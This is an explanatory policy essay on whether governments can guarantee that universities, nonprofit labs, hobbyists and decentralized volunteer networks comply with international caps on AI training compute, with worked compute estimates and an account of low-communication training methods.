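# Decentralized and open-source AI developers and the limits of national compliance pledges

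## Who these developers are and what a national pledge means

A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, but universities, nonprofit laboratories, hobbyists, and groups of strangers who pool their computers over the internet also train and modify models. Most of them publish what they make for anyone to download. No national regulator watches them closely, and until recently regulators had little reason to.

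These developers start to matter once governments negotiate limits on AI. A treaty binds the states that join it but doesn't directly bind companies or individuals, so each government has to pass a law, assign an agency to enforce it, and find the people who break it. A state that accepts a ceiling on how large a model anyone may train is therefore promising that everyone under its jurisdiction will comply, including people it has never heard of. The value of that promise depends on where the ceiling is set and how much those people can build.

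### Weights, compute and openness

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next token in a text. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over trillions of tokens until the predictions are good. This process accounts for nearly all the expense. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run or change the model without involving its developer.

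The usual measure of a training run's size is the arithmetic it takes, in FLOP (floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers). A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per weight per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how each weight should change takes about twice as many, or four more. The estimate is crude, but developers still rely on it. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, for example, the AI company Magic plots its own models and competing open ones against this quantity.

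The word "active" is needed because many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model splits most of its weights into blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. The total number of parameters can then grow without the work per token growing to match, as Wojdyla (2026) explains in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, so headline sizes can mislead. A model with 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary "dense" model with 23 billion.

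FLOP measure the amount of computation in a training run. Hardware is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that training normally uses, and real runs achieve some fraction of that. A thousand H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their peak for 80 days do about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a hundred would take 800 days to do the same. A rule that counts only chips can therefore miss a large training run done slowly on a small cluster.

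Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, on far less data, to give it a new skill or manner or to remove a restraint. It takes little compute because compute scales with the number of training tokens. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens and the fine-tuning uses ten million, the fine-tuning takes less than a millionth of the compute.

People use "open" for two different things. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. An open-source model also comes with its training code and enough information about its data for someone else to rebuild the model. Most of what the press calls open source is only open-weight. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for a specific account of a model's training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none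 included that account.

A true open-source release includes much more than the model's weights. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how one open lab, Marin, prepared the data for a single large training run. Marin gathered 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens, removed duplicates and leaked test answers, and ran just over a thousand small training experiments to decide how often to sample each kind of text. The list of sources, the processing code and the records of those experiments are public. Open weights give an outsider a model to modify, but a release like this also provides a good part of the knowledge needed to make the next one, though not the chips.

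### Why control looked manageable

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* why computing power seemed so convenient to govern. Training a large model took many chips with very fast connections between them, which in practice meant one big data center. Such buildings are easy to detect, and few organizations can afford them. By the paper's figures, the largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, the power used by about 80,000 households.

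Under those conditions, a national pledge is fairly easy to carry out. The government has a short list of firms, each with a known address and a legal department, and the firm that trains a model usually owns or rents the chips under its own name. The government therefore knows whom to contact if it wants to stop a training run. It can ignore everyone else, on the assumption that nobody outside the list could reach the limit.

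Distributed and decentralized training both complicate that picture, and Kryś and colleagues argue that policy debate tends to confuse them. In distributed training, one organization spreads a run across several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. This makes the run harder to detect, but a single company is still in charge and a government can still bind it. Decentralized training uses computers that many independent parties contribute over the internet, with little or no central control, so the short list of firms is not much help to a government.

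A third pressure is that small organizations have begun to do large runs on donated chips in ordinary data centers, without spreading the chips across many sites.

### Four kinds of developer

How hard it is to bind a developer to a pledge depends partly on its size, but also on where its money comes from, who owns the hardware, and whether anyone can order a halt.

| Developer | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who could order a stop |
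|---|---|---|---|
| University and publicly funded labs | Taxpayers, universities | The state or the university | The funder, the university or the computing center |
| Nonprofit open labs | Donors | Usually a cloud company | The lab's managers or the chip owner |
| Hobbyists | Themselves | Themselves, or a rental service | Only the hobbyist, unless the chips are rented |
| Networks of volunteers or paid strangers | Participants, sometimes investors | The participants | Whoever runs the coordinating software, if anyone does |

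The table omits large companies that publish their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, because they are conventional firms that their governments can find. They matter here because they supply many of the models that hobbyists modify. In August 2026, by Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

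**Publicly funded labs.** Switzerland has the clearest case. Two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus family of models with the national supercomputing center, CSCS. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the larger version is a dense model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens with up to 4,096 graphics processors. The formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team released everything with the model, including the training code, intermediate copies of the model and the scripts that rebuild the dataset.

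The developers of Apertus would be among the easiest to bring under a treaty. Public institutions trained the model on a public machine, so a Swiss government pledge to stay below some limit would mostly restrict the government itself. The team also seems inclined to comply with rules. It dropped documents from any website whose owner had opted out of AI crawlers, applied those opt-outs retroactively to older copies of the web, and aimed to satisfy the data provisions of the European Union's AI Act, although Switzerland is not a member.

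The Swiss government can stop CSCS from training the next version of Apertus, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. People downloaded the model more than four million times within a year, although weaknesses on key tasks still held it back (Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). Version 1.5 is already out, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page.

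Apertus is also unusually big for a university project. Stanford's shared research cluster, Marlowe, is a better guide to the usual upper end of academic computing. Marlowe's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* reports that the cluster gave 192 H100s to a 32-billion-parameter model for its first "hero run", a period in which one project gets a large block of the machine. At 40 percent of peak performance, 192 H100s would need about 80 days to do 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a twelfth of the computation Apertus took. Most academic groups have much less computing power than Marlowe gave that project.

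### Marin's 535-billion-parameter run

**Nonprofit open labs**, such as Marin, have moved fastest. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024 with chips that Google lent them. They first aimed to match Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, and Marin's model equaled or beat it on 16 of 19 tests. A 32-billion-parameter model followed in 2025. On most days, one person kept its training run going, according to the Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

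Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that aims to bring frontier-scale AI to academia. The full-time staff grew from one to ten within about a year, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang funded the next step with what Open Athena, in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), describes as a gift of compute. CoreWeave, a commercial cloud company, hosts the chips.

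The run that this paid for began in mid-August 2026. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion parameters in total and 23 billion active, and the team trained it on 18 trillion tokens:

6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Other published compute figures offer a check on that number. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives figures for two earlier Marin models, about 1 × 10²³ FLOP for one with 16 billion active parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens, and 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for one with 2 billion active parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens. The formula reproduces both. At launch, when the plan was to train the 535B model on 18.75 trillion tokens, the Chinese technology site Huxiu put the total at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The formula gives 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that plan.

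The team trained on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for roughly 80 days, averaging about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. Wojdyla reports that this was 21.5 percent of the chips' theoretical maximum. That implies a maximum of around 2.2 × 10¹⁵ per chip, equivalent to a little over two H100s, though Nvidia's own rating is nearer two and a half. The whole cluster was therefore equivalent to roughly 1,700 to 1,900 H100s. It fits in eleven cabinets and, at around 120 kilowatts each, would draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly a hundredth of what the largest runs were using in 2025. Nobody would recognize it as an AI training site from the street or in a satellite photograph.

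Apertus, a year earlier, used about two and a half times as much compute as Marin's model despite having less than a seventh as many parameters. Ranking open projects by parameter count would therefore put these two in the wrong order by compute.

Pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from bulk text, finished on November 5, nearly four weeks before the date Open Athena had announced, December 1. Dial had allowed 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. Judging by Hall's account from September, the run was uneventful. The model's prediction errors, called losses, fell along the forecast curve, and the system recovered automatically when hardware failed. This is significant for a ten-person team because training at this scale used to require a large staff to keep the run going, and a shortage of such people was itself a sort of barrier.

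The model's quality is less certain. It still needs post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, and open labs are weaker at this phase. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) complains that the open software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is immature and that very little good data for it is public. After post-training, Marin's previous model, Snowball, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, by the lab's own evaluation. Snowball is an imperfect guide because it used only a twentieth of the new run's compute. Dial places the 535-billion-parameter model among those approaching the frontier but does not expect it to be users' first choice.

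A state could easily detect and stop Marin's training run, but stopping it might achieve little. The lab published the design, the data, the forecast and a live chart of progress while the run was under way. Open Athena employs all the full-time engineers and CoreWeave controls the machines, so an order to either would end the training. But Marin also publishes its code and intermediate copies of its models, so another group with enough chips could continue from the last copy. Ai2, a nonprofit institute in Seattle, also equips such groups. In October 2026 it released software for training mixture-of-experts models with up to about a trillion parameters, described in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026).

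### Hobbyists and networks

**Hobbyists** rarely train anything large from scratch. They fine-tune models that others have paid to train. The main obstacle is memory. Standard training takes 16 bytes per parameter by Wojdyla's figure, so adjusting every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model would take over a terabyte, far more than a gaming computer has. Hobbyists get round this by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged, or by splitting the model across several people's computers. With *Petals*, a free tool from the open research collaboration BigScience, each user loads part of a model and connects to others who hold the rest. People with one consumer graphics card can use it to run and fine-tune models as large as the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It generates up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is slow but fast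 enough for a chatbot.

Nobody knows how many people modify existing models. They need no permission, and unless they rent chips by the hour, they leave no record that a government would normally see. Each of them adds a trivial amount of compute to what the original developer used, so whether they can break an agreement depends on whether it limits only the training of new models or also the modification of existing ones.

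**Networks** go further and pool machines to train a shared model. The idea is older than modern AI. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak and was the first computing pool of any kind to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second. Kryś and colleagues cite it as a sign of how much hardware the public might contribute, but warn that the figure does not carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different workload.

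Today's networks have both idealistic and commercial aims. In *Democratizing AI*, Nous Research presents its Psyche network as a way for anyone to help train large models on idle hardware. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that other startups want to pay people for the use of their gaming PCs, so far mainly to run models, and have not proved that the business makes money. Investors had put around $145 million into the best-known decentralized-training startups by mid-2025. The larger efforts, such as INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, have trained models of 10 billion parameters or more.

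"Decentralized" can overstate how leaderless these projects are. Kryś and colleagues point out that most networks either merge everyone's work through one server or have an organization that assigns tasks and monitors the machines, and they knew of no training network in 2025 that had neither. A government can act on such a server or organization if it is within that government's jurisdiction, but several projects intend to remove it.

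As of December 2026, CrowdGPT is at the small end of the range. Its first model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters. The weights are random, and the plan is for volunteers to download them and train the model together. Training it on a trillion tokens, which would be remarkable for a volunteer project, would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or one six-hundredth of Marin's run. The files had 712 downloads in the preceding month.

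CrowdGPT is too small for any plausible limit on compute to cover, and it would be hard to police. The suggested citation lists a single author under a screen name, and participants could be anywhere. The author could presumably take the website down, but the license lets anyone copy the code and continue the project. Anyone could also recreate the random starting weights exactly, because the recipe for generating them is published. A government that wanted to stop CrowdGPT would have to find its pseudonymous author, possibly abroad, and then anyone who had made a copy.

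## What it would take for a state to guarantee compliance

A government that couldn't find CrowdGPT's author could still promise to search for them. A ceiling on AI training appears to require a stronger promise, and it matters a good deal which of the two a state has made.

A compliance guarantee is a state's promise that no person or organization under its jurisdiction will break an agreed limit while the agreement lasts. A single violation breaks the guarantee, even if the state enforced its law diligently. A state can also keep a guarantee without doing anything, if nobody in the country happens to own enough chips to break the limit. A pledge of effort is a promise to take stated measures against violations, such as licensing large computers or prosecuting offenders. The state keeps this pledge by taking those measures, even if someone still breaks the limit.

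International lawyers similarly distinguish between obligations of result and obligations of conduct, and they often find only an obligation of conduct even where a treaty's wording sounds stronger. For example, the law of the sea makes states responsible for ensuring that the seabed-mining companies they sponsor follow the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, interprets "to ensure" as a duty to use adequate means and make the best possible efforts. A sponsoring state isn't automatically liable for a company's violation. It is responsible only for its own failures, and it isn't liable for damage if it has adopted laws and administrative measures reasonably suited to securing compliance.

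A treaty in which states promise to "ensure" that nobody trains above some limit would probably commit them only to making an effort, unless its drafters said otherwise. Existing AI law requires even less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies only one binding international instrument, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which lets its parties choose how to treat the private sector. Some proposals would require a result. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would gain assurance that neither they "nor anyone else" is advancing AI capabilities. A state that tried hard but missed a project would not have provided that assurance.

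In some fields, a state can easily guarantee compliance. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Only states carry out such tests, so a state complies by controlling its own conduct, and even the poorest can refrain from testing. Under a treaty to cut sulfur dioxide, by contrast, power companies and drivers must change their behavior. The government needs a statute, detailed regulations, competent officials and money, and even developed Western states have not been able to build such systems with confidence that they will work. Limits on AI training resemble the test ban while only a few large firms can exceed them, but become more like the sulfur treaties as more people gain the ability to do so.

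### What the state needs, and what its partner needs

A state can credibly guarantee that private developers will comply only if it could prevent a violation by anyone able to commit one. It would have to know about each such developer's project, have legal authority over it, and be able to stop it in time.

The responsible agency needs to know who is running a project and roughly how much compute it will use before the project crosses the limit. States have failed at this with goods much bulkier than software. International inspectors who examined Iraq's nuclear weapons program in the early 1990s found that it had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among others. Chayes and Chayes remark that these countries presumably had the greatest will and ability to control such exports.

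A state has legal authority when the law lets it order a person or company to stop and requires them to obey. A state that lacks this authority at home can usually pass a law to create it, and other states are unlikely to accept the missing law as an excuse. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, and the United States later took Britain to arbitration. According to ILA (2014), a report by the International Law Association, the tribunal rejected Britain's plea that English constitutional law kept it from interfering with private acts. But domestic legislation cannot give a state's police the power to switch off a computer in another country.

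"In time" is partly a matter of arithmetic. If an agreement caps the compute used to train a model, the violation happens when the running total passes the cap:

days available = limit ÷ compute per day

Marin's recent training run used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 80 days, or 3.1 × 10²² a day. It would have exceeded a hypothetical limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on day 32, so the authorities would have had about a month to notice the run, obtain an order and enforce it. A cluster ten times as fast would have left them three days. One a tenth as fast would have left most of a year, but the run would have been harder to notice. Once the limit has been exceeded, the developer can publish the weights. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even the developer has no control over the weights after publication. An order that arrives after that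 can punish someone but can't recover the weights.

A state's treaty partner must also be able to see that all of these conditions hold, or it may not believe the guarantee. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational for one side only if it is confident enough that the other is constrained too. This is an old theme in the study of cooperation between states. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, lists the ability to tell cooperation from defection among the conditions for reciprocity.

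Putnam (1988) introduced the idea of involuntary defection for leaders who sincerely make a deal and then can't get it carried out at home. Putnam was thinking mainly of parliaments and interest groups, but also gave the example of a labor union that withholds cooperation from an austerity program its government has agreed to. A programmer who ignores a training limit is in a similar position. Putnam argued that fear of involuntary defection can wreck a negotiation as thoroughly as fear of cheating. Much of the best-known work on credible promises doesn't help with this problem, because it concerns states that might not want to keep their word. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state can make a commitment believable by tying its own hands, so that breaking it becomes impossible or ruinous, as Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*. That binds the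 government but doesn't control what independent developers do on their own computers.

A state may be able to satisfy its partner that its big companies are complying. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Small developers have had less attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the violator is a well-resourced state and leaves less capable adversaries to future work. A state can open the records of a national supercomputer to foreign inspectors, but it has no comparable record to prove that nobody is fine-tuning a model at home.

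### The case against guarantees, premise by premise

Put together, these conditions yield an argument that no state can guarantee compliance:

1. To guarantee compliance credibly, a state must know about, have authority over, and be able to stop in time every developer under its jurisdiction that is able to break the limit.
2. Some developers escape at least one of these conditions.
3. Some of the developers who escape are able to break the limit.
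4. Therefore no state can credibly guarantee compliance.

Deterrence can substitute for control only while few developers are able to break the limit. This weakens one objection to premise 1, which is that a state doesn't need to know about every developer if its penalties deter them all, including those it would never catch. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer able to break the limit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year. With twenty such developers, the state should expect one violation every fifty years, which a partner might accept as good enough. With 100,000, it should expect a hundred violations every year.

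A state could also take away the means, for example by restricting who can buy or rent large numbers of chips. Premise 1 would still hold, but it would apply to a smaller group.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, because premises 2 and 3 imply only that such developers exist somewhere, not that every country has one. A state with very few AI chips and tight control of its internet might have none, and it could honestly guarantee compliance. This exception is unlikely to apply to the countries whose promises matter most in an AI agreement.

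### Four hard cases

Premise 2 is easiest to judge from particular developers.

All of the conditions hold for a **state-funded university lab**, at least while it is training. As with Apertus, the public bodies behind it know what is running and can cancel the job. If such a lab broke a limit, the most likely explanation would be that the government had allowed it or hadn't asked. Whether a government allowed a release or couldn't prevent it also matters in China's case. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If it settled on openness, other states could fairly call the resulting releases a choice, but they would be wrong to count them as evidence that China can't control its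 developers.

The state lacks the knowledge it would need to stop a **hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded model**. It has ordinary authority over someone living on its territory and could seize the computer if it knew which one. But some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷, or 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A good gaming card sustaining 5 × 10¹³ operations a second would finish in under three hours. Even if the state were alerted when the job started, it would have trouble reaching the right house in time. It has a better chance of limiting large-scale use of the model afterward, since running a model at scale still takes specialized chips that are mostly in large clusters, as Kryś and colleagues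 observe.

For a **network with computers in twenty countries and a pseudonymous coordinator**, the missing condition is authority. Governments may well know that the project exists, because it has to advertise for participants, but they don't know who the coordinator is, so they don't know which of them, if any, has jurisdiction over that person. Each government can act against the participants in its own territory. If the twenty countries contribute equal shares of computing power and one removes all its machines, the network loses 5 percent of its capacity, and a run that would have taken 80 days takes about 84. It may lose less, because a network without a central server can reorganize itself when machines drop out and accept replacements. All twenty governments acting together could do much more, provided that all of them had joined the agreement and no machines appeared in another country.

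It is also unclear which country's guarantee such a network would break, because no single country would have hosted a training run above the limit. Each could claim to have kept its promise unless the agreement counted taking part in such a run as a violation.

A **foundation in one country that uses chips in another** gives governments more to act on, since it has managers, a bank account and a hosting contract, but the powers needed to control it are split between two states. The foundation's home state can order the managers to stop, but if they refuse or have left, it has no power over the machines and can't stop the project in time. The host state can have the electricity cut off within the hour, but it may know only that a foreign customer is renting chips, not what they are computing. If the host state is outside the agreement, it also has no duty to act.

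*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) leaves open several questions about cases like this, including how to get commitments from every state that hosts large amounts of compute, since such a state could rent it to a party to the agreement, and how to decide whether the cloud provider or the customer is to blame for a violation. It suggests that reporting requirements might help, because the provider or its government should notice a violation sooner than an international inspector would. If the provider's state and the customer's state both belonged to the agreement and the provider had to report violations, the two governments could together guarantee compliance that neither could guarantee alone.

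### Why the limit decides it

The examples of the hobbyist and the network are enough to establish premise 2. They don't establish premise 3, that some of the developers who escape control can also break the limit, and the argument's success depends on it. A developer's ability to break the limit depends entirely on the number in the treaty and on what the developer can build. That number has little to do with how hard the developer is to find or stop.

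If the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, Marin's run would fall short of it by a factor of forty and Apertus's by a factor of sixteen. A state could guarantee that neither project would exceed the limit with its present machines, even if officials had never heard of the projects. Both would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but a state could still guarantee compliance because it can find and stop them. To undermine that guarantee, a developer would have to be both hard to control and capable of 10²⁴ FLOP. A large network of strangers is the obvious candidate, so the legal question depends on whether such a network is technically able to train at that scale.

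By contrast, any hobbyist with a suitable computer can violate a limit on modifying capable open-weight models, so practically no country where people own such computers can guarantee compliance with it. A government could therefore honestly guarantee compliance with one limit but not another, even with the same police and laws.

A guarantee that is sound when a government signs the treaty could also become unsound some years later, even if that government has not relaxed anything. Another twentyfold jump in compute, like the one from Snowball to Marin's latest run, would bring the lab to half of 10²⁶ FLOP. That jump might not happen, since it would depend on donors, and a government could still stop it. But cheaper chips and published methods are also available to developers who are harder to find.

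### Is a guarantee the right thing to ask for?

An obvious objection is that this standard is absurd, since every state has smugglers and polluters, yet nobody concludes that states can't make treaties about smuggling and pollution. Chayes and Chayes compare treaty compliance to highway speed limits in the United States, where the police seem content with traffic that averages perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. In their view, the aim is to keep violations at an acceptable level. The International Court of Justice took a compatible line in its 2025 opinion on climate change, quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025). It held that a state may be responsible for its own lack of diligence if it fails to take the measures needed to limit private emissions.

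This is an accurate account of what international law normally demands. It shows that a state can make a respectable promise about private developers without guaranteeing what they will do. Such a promise need not be lax. The seabed judges said that riskier activities require stricter diligence, and that measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as knowledge advances. A state that pledged to police dangerous AI projects but assigned only two officials to the job would be in breach even if nothing went wrong.

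The comparison with pollution is also less reassuring because a training limit applies to each model separately. A state can miss a few violators and still meet its target for total sulfur emissions, since cleaner power plants can make up for dirtier ones. But if one laboratory exceeds a training limit, other laboratories' compliance does not offset the violation.

How much that matters depends on what the limit is for. If two governments cap training because each fears that the other will pull ahead, a hobbyist's violation doesn't change where they stand relative to each other. States have tolerated much worse violations. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar station at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that plainly violated its missile-defense treaty with the United States. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered withdrawing because, according to Chayes and Chayes,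 the radar didn't threaten the treaty's basic bargain. But if governments adopt the cap because a single model above it might cause a catastrophe, each has good reason to care whether anyone in the other's country trains such a model, even if the other government did its best to prevent it.

Writing the guarantee into the treaty as a sign of seriousness, and overlooking the small breaches, could weaken a state's other promises, because the state would be promising the impossible. Putnam describes how negotiators at the 1978 Bonn economic summit worried less about cheating than about whether each leader could deliver. The Americans took pains to explain what President Carter could not promise on energy, so that the others would believe what he did promise. Afterwards Carter told the press that each leader had been careful "not to promise more than he can deliver". Simmons notes that states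 don't ratify treaties at random. If they mostly keep their treaties, part of the reason may be that they mostly sign ones they expect to be able to keep. That record would be a poor guide to how a guarantee about hobbyists would fare.

Human rights treaties are a partial counterexample. Many governments have ratified them and fallen far short, yet Chayes and Chayes still credit them with moving behavior in the right direction over time. But the parties to those treaties expected slow and uneven compliance. A state that gives up a military or economic advantage in exchange for another state's restraint has less room to wait for compliance to improve. A guarantee that a state can't keep would also make every private violation a breach by the state. The law of treaties lets a party suspend an agreement after a material breach by the other side. A hobbyist's fine-tuning run would probably not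 qualify, but a government looking for a way out could argue that it did.

A guarantee is still desirable because a pledge of effort leaves room for excuses, some of which will be false. Putnam warned that a government may pass off a deliberate defection as an involuntary one. In AI, it could fund a large training run through a nominally independent foundation and express regret when the news came out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists determining whether a government is behind a company's violation as an unsolved problem. Under a guarantee, the state would be in breach either way, so the excuse would not help it.

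That reason applies most strongly to large training runs, which a state might want to disguise and which it has the best chance of finding and stopping. It applies very little to fine-tuning on a gaming computer, because a government could do that secretly in its own laboratories without having anyone pose as a hobbyist.

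## Decentralized training: how it works and how large it can get

A network of strangers can undermine a government's guarantee about large training runs only if it can carry one out. By March 2026, one such network had trained a model with 72 billion parameters. It used methods that need much less communication than standard training, which requires connections thousands of times faster than the ordinary internet that links the network's machines. A few years ago, before researchers developed these methods, it was reasonable to assume that such a network couldn't carry out a large run.

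Companies that spread a training run over several of their own sites use many of the same methods as decentralized projects such as INTELLECT-1, a model from the startup Prime Intellect, but reassurances about one kind of training may not apply to the other. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* uses "decentralized" mostly for companies' own data centers. It cites two compute-governance researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who think only around a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even across several sites. That is a good reason not to worry much about distributed training, but it doesn't show what thousands of small owners could do together. Big companies can also pay for better connections between their sites, while volunteers have to use the connections they have. Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with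 fiber companies to link its data centers, according to the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel.

### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to share out a training run is to give every computer a full copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each round then has four steps:

1. Each computer works through its portion and calculates how every weight should change. This list of changes, one number per weight, is the gradient.
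2. The computers send each other their gradients.
3. They average them.
4. Every computer applies the same averaged change, so all the copies stay identical.

Engineers call this data parallelism. The second step is difficult because in every round the computers have to send a message as long as the model itself.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for home users. Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, takes a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. At 63 million tokens per round, training takes about 235,000 rounds. If each number in the gradient takes 32 bits, and each computer has to send and receive the whole list over a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, then

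2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per round

235,000 rounds × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

Recruiting more volunteers wouldn't shorten the eight days, because that time depends on the size of the model and the speed of each person's internet connection. Keeping each exchange under ten minutes on the same connection would limit the network to a model of about 600 million parameters, slightly smaller than the one CrowdGPT hopes to train.

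Slow connections are mostly not a problem inside a data center. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) puts the usual speed there at around 500 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times the 200 megabits a second it gives for the internet. Distance also adds delay. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, told Transformer that every connection along the way adds a fixed delay and that signals in fiber travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light. Erdil considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

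### Sending fewer and smaller updates

Most decentralized runs rely on a simple change to this procedure. Instead of averaging after every step, each participant trains alone for many steps and only then compares results with the others. The best-known version, DiLoCo, dates from 2023. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, gives a clear account of it. All M participants start from the same weights. Each takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The network then averages the differences:

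average change = (1/M) × the sum over participants of (old weights − new weights)

It treats that average as one very large gradient and applies it to the shared model. This second, "outer" update also carries over some momentum from earlier outer updates, which gives a much better model than plain averaging.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the result isn't identical to ordinary training. Epoch reports that the original DiLoCo experiments ran up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. In Epoch's DeepSeek example, exchanging every 500 steps would alone cut communication time from 5,000 years to ten.

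The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. Epoch calculates that if the same pattern held up to 10,000 participants, the network would need about six times as much compute as a data center to train a model of the same quality. That is a long extrapolation from small experiments, but even if it is right, a network with plenty of cheap hardware could compensate by training for longer.

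The updates can also be much shorter. One method is to round each number to 8 or 4 bits instead of 32. Another is to send only the largest changes and save the rest, adding them to later updates so that nothing is lost for good. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that did both. In each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for the value and 12 bits for its position:

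(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Participants in that run also took 30 steps between exchanges. Together, the two reductions amount to a factor of about 4,400, which would cut Epoch's 5,000 years to just over one year.

Communication also matters less if the chips don't have to wait for it. Streaming DiLoCo divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. The newer Google method also doesn't wait for slow or broken participants. Once enough participants have reported, a central program merges their updates, giving more weight to participants that have processed more text.

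Google simulated hardware failures in training runs on 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year. Conventional training did useful work 18 percent of the time, or 40 percent if the system could continue on the surviving chips. Dividing the chips into 16 semi-independent groups raised the figure to 86 percent. These results are modeled, since the physical experiments used only on the order of a thousand chips. They show why a company with enormous data centers would want training methods that also suit volunteers. Improvements in low-communication training are therefore likely to help frontier companies too, and won't necessarily narrow their lead.

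### Splitting the model

DiLoCo is poorly suited to small computers because every participant needs enough memory for the entire model and the data structures used to train it. In the Covenant run, each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s (Nvidia data-center chips more powerful than the H100), which rules out practically every household.

Pluralis Research, an Australian-founded startup, instead splits the model itself. A language model processes text through a series of layers. In pipeline parallelism, one computer holds the first few layers and passes its results to a second computer that holds the next few, and so on. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes using this method to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 32 layers split into seven stages. Several machines held copies of each stage, so work could be rerouted around any that failed.

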